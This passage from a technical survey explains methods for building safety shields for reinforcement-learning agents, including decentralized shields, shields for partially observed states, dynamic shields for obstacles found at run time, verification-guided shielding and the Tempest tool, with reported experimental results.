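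The method has to compute the joint shield first, which took about five minutes here. Splitting that shield took less than 30 seconds. The robots then no longer need to communicate, but the joint game still grows exponentially.

The other repair avoids the joint game by having each shield guarantee that its valve is open only during its own time slots. The first tank gets steps 1 and 2 of every four, and the second gets steps 3 and 4. The valves are then never open together, and each shield is synthesized from a game with one tank and a clock.

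A tank with a capacity of 9 stays within its limits if it opens its valve at the start of its slot when its level is 4 or lower, and otherwise waits. If it opens the valve, its level rises to at most 8 and is no lower at the start of the next slot than at the start of this one. If it waits, it has at least 5 units and loses at most 4. However, a tank at level 3 may not use the pump during the other tank's slot, even if the other tank is full and the pump is idle.

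With a capacity of 8, no shield exists under the same guarantee, although the joint game has one. A tank that starts its slot at level 4 may overflow if its valve opens and may run dry before its next slot if the valve stays closed. From every other level, the environment can bring the tank to level 4 by the start of its next slot.

Each shield must also enforce what it guarantees. If each shield only assumed that the other would leave the pump alone, a solver would find a shield for each tank, but both valves could open at once.

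### One shield per agent

In their study of cars driving in a row, Brorholt and colleagues rule out such circular reasoning by putting the agents in order. Each agent's shield may rely only on guarantees from agents earlier in the order, so the first agent's shield relies on no other agent. If a shield exists for every agent under these assumptions, the shields together enforce the safety requirement without communication.

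The car example shows why assumptions are necessary. In the model, both cars stop after a collision. If a middle car is hit from behind, it can no longer control its distance from the car ahead, and no shield for the middle car can prevent this. A shield does exist if the car behind is guaranteed not to hit it. With the 50-metre limit, computing the separate shields took 3 seconds, compared with 78 minutes for a joint shield.

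The second test is a chemical plant with ten storage units that supply one another and two consumers. No unit may overflow, and the last two may not run dry. These two cannot guarantee this by themselves, because each has only one outside supplier, which may not meet the demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore require that no unit ever run dry. This stricter requirement blocks some harmless behaviour, such as emptying a unit that is not currently needed. Computing a joint shield was infeasible, but because many units are alike, two shield computations covered all ten in less than a second.

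They also compared the cost of the agents' behaviour. In each case, they trained the shielded agents one after another. They ran MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for training several agents together, without a shield.

| System | Lowest cost, shielded agents | Lowest cost, MAPPO without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cars | 26,435 | 16,854 |
| Chemical plant | 172 | 291 |

The best MAPPO cars achieved their low cost by driving very close together and risking a crash, so safer driving meant a higher cost. In the plant, the shielded agents were safer and had a lower cost. The restrictions also made learning easier, since each agent could learn a small task while the others behaved predictably.

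Brorholt and colleagues call finding suitable guarantees "an art". They chose theirs by hand and left automating the search to future work. The method therefore suits systems with a natural order of responsibility, such as cars in a row, better than systems where all agents compete for the same resource, such as a pump.

### Smaller models when part of the state is hidden

When the agent sees only part of the state, the number of beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of states, so halving a model can reduce the work by much more than half. Carr and colleagues divide a map into quadrants and compute a shield for each. Each quadrant's model includes the states just across its border, where play stops. At run time, each shield receives the part of the belief that lies in its quadrant, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow.

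They prove that no allowed action leads into an unsafe state, but not that an allowed action always exists. For example, the robot on the ledge needs opposite moves in positions 1 and 3. If a designer puts these positions into different submodels and the robot doesn't know which position it is in, no move satisfies both shields.

This did not lead to violations in the experiments, which covered four kinds of grid world:

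| Agent | Violations during learning | Successful runs during learning | Successful runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 25% | 40% |
| One shield for the whole model | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Separate shields | 0 | 75% | 95% |

Carr and colleagues state that the method handles environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than earlier methods could, but they measured a smaller gain. In three of the four grid worlds, the largest solvable model grew from 257 to 401 states, from 1,201 to 4,609 and from 9,690 to 49,235, a factor of about five at most. In the fourth, it grew from 10,368 to at least 16,391. The separate shields also solved a larger version of this world, whose full model the program could not build within the time limit. On the largest model in each world that both methods could solve, the separate shields took between a quarter and a seventh of the time.

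### Requirements that arrive at run time

A robot in unknown terrain learns where the obstacles are only when its sensors detect them, so its safety requirement changes as it moves. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) computes one maximally permissive shield in advance for each possible obstacle, then combines the shields for the obstacles that are present at run time. With 400 possible obstacles this takes 400 computations, whereas preparing for every combination would take 2^400.

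The small tank shows how two shields combine, one against overflow and one against running dry. With a capacity of 8, taking only the actions that both allow gives exactly the shield from the full game. With a capacity of 5, the overflow shield never allows a closed valve to open, while the other shield allows only opening it at level 1. No action remains in that state, so the algorithm deletes it. Waiting at level 2 may now lead to a deleted state, so the algorithm deletes level 2 as well. The deletions continue until no states are left, which is correct because no shield exists for this tank.

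Combining shields in this way does not reduce permissiveness. Any strategy that meets both requirements also meets each one separately, so the two maximally permissive shields both allow it. Deleting the states with no allowed actions then leaves the maximally permissive shield for the combination. However, the designer must list all possible requirements in advance, and with continuous variables the method still has the usual weaknesses of a grid.

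In the experiments, a simulated vehicle steered around obstacles that it could detect only at close range. Preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Combining shields was up to five times as fast as computing a new one at every step, but it still took from a fraction of a second to several seconds. In the model, the vehicle makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds, so it would often have to wait for its shield.

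The shield also treats everything beyond the sensors' range as unsafe, so that the vehicle never enters an area from which the next shield cannot protect it. Corsi and colleagues expect this to matter little, since distant obstacles rarely affect the next move. All runs were safe, but the vehicle sometimes got stuck.

### Switching the shield off where the agent is proven safe

A finished shield can also slow down the agent. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built one that checks 1,000 formulas before every action. Synthesis took less than three seconds, but in Particle World, a simple navigation task, the shield made episodes take 31 to 40 times as long. It corrected only 5 to 11% of actions.

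They therefore verify the trained neural network first. One program divides the possible inputs into regions and samples each region to estimate whether the network behaves safely there. A second program, Marabou, then tries to prove this for the regions that look safe. The shield runs only in the remaining regions. The method merges about 60,000 small regions into fewer large ones so that it can quickly check whether an input needs the shield. Some safe inputs end up in the shielded part, which adds running time but doesn't make the system less safe.

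Marabou found unsafe inputs for all five networks selected for Particle World, although none had collided in 100 random trials. After 1.4 to 2.3 hours of verification per network, the shield had to run in only 29 to 45% of steps, but an episode still took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. In a second task, where a robot navigates without a map, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. Sampling replaced the formal proof for that task to save time, so safety is only probable where the shield is off.

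Even a formal proof covers only the network the verifier checked. If the agent continues to learn, someone has to verify it again. The verifier also has to check that the network chooses only actions the shield allows. Checking for immediate violations is not enough, because an action such as opening the small tank's valve at level 4 leads to a violation later.

### Tempest and the cost of writing a model

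Many researchers in reinforcement learning have never used a shield, even for small problems. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this mainly to a lack of software. They describe their program, Tempest, as the only available tool for computing shields in environments that involve chance. Users previously had to run Tempest from the command line and connect its output to their own code. A new Python library, TempestPy, connects it to Gymnasium, an interface that many training programs use.

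Tempest's user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold. Tempest applies the threshold to each action separately, which does not limit the total risk. If no action meets the threshold, it allows the least risky ones. Only a threshold of zero gives the guarantee of an ordinary safety game, and only if the agent starts in the winning region.

Pranger and Könighofer tested the library on two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents rarely fell in and earned high rewards early, while unshielded agents kept falling in throughout training. In the second, an opponent patrols the map. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal and avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to evade the opponent reliably.

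The software writes the model automatically for these grid worlds, but the user has to write the model for any other system in a specialised modelling language. Tempest also stores every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which solvers for safety games without chance have used for years.

### Which sacrifices keep the proof intact

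A method can be useless for a particular system if its shield blocks too much or its program fails to find a shield, but neither problem makes the method unsafe. The safety proof weakens only when the method leaves out possible behaviour, allows some risk or cannot show that the agent will always have an allowed action.

| Sacrifice | Where it occurs | Safety proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | leaving out variables that do not affect safety; separate shields for independent tanks | intact |
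| Permissiveness | splitting a joint shield; guarantees between agents; treating unseen areas as unsafe | intact |
| Completeness | grids; guarantees between agents | intact |
| Generality | special coordinates; a list of requirements fixed in advance; a network that no longer learns | intact |
| Strength of the guarantee | sampling instead of proof; positive risk thresholds; submodels that may leave no allowed action | weaker |

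Even a proof that still holds applies only to the model, which may be inaccurate. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones, even though their task involved only two agents on a grid. Splitting a system can make each model easier to check, but it also adds assumptions about how the parts interact, and these can be wrong too.
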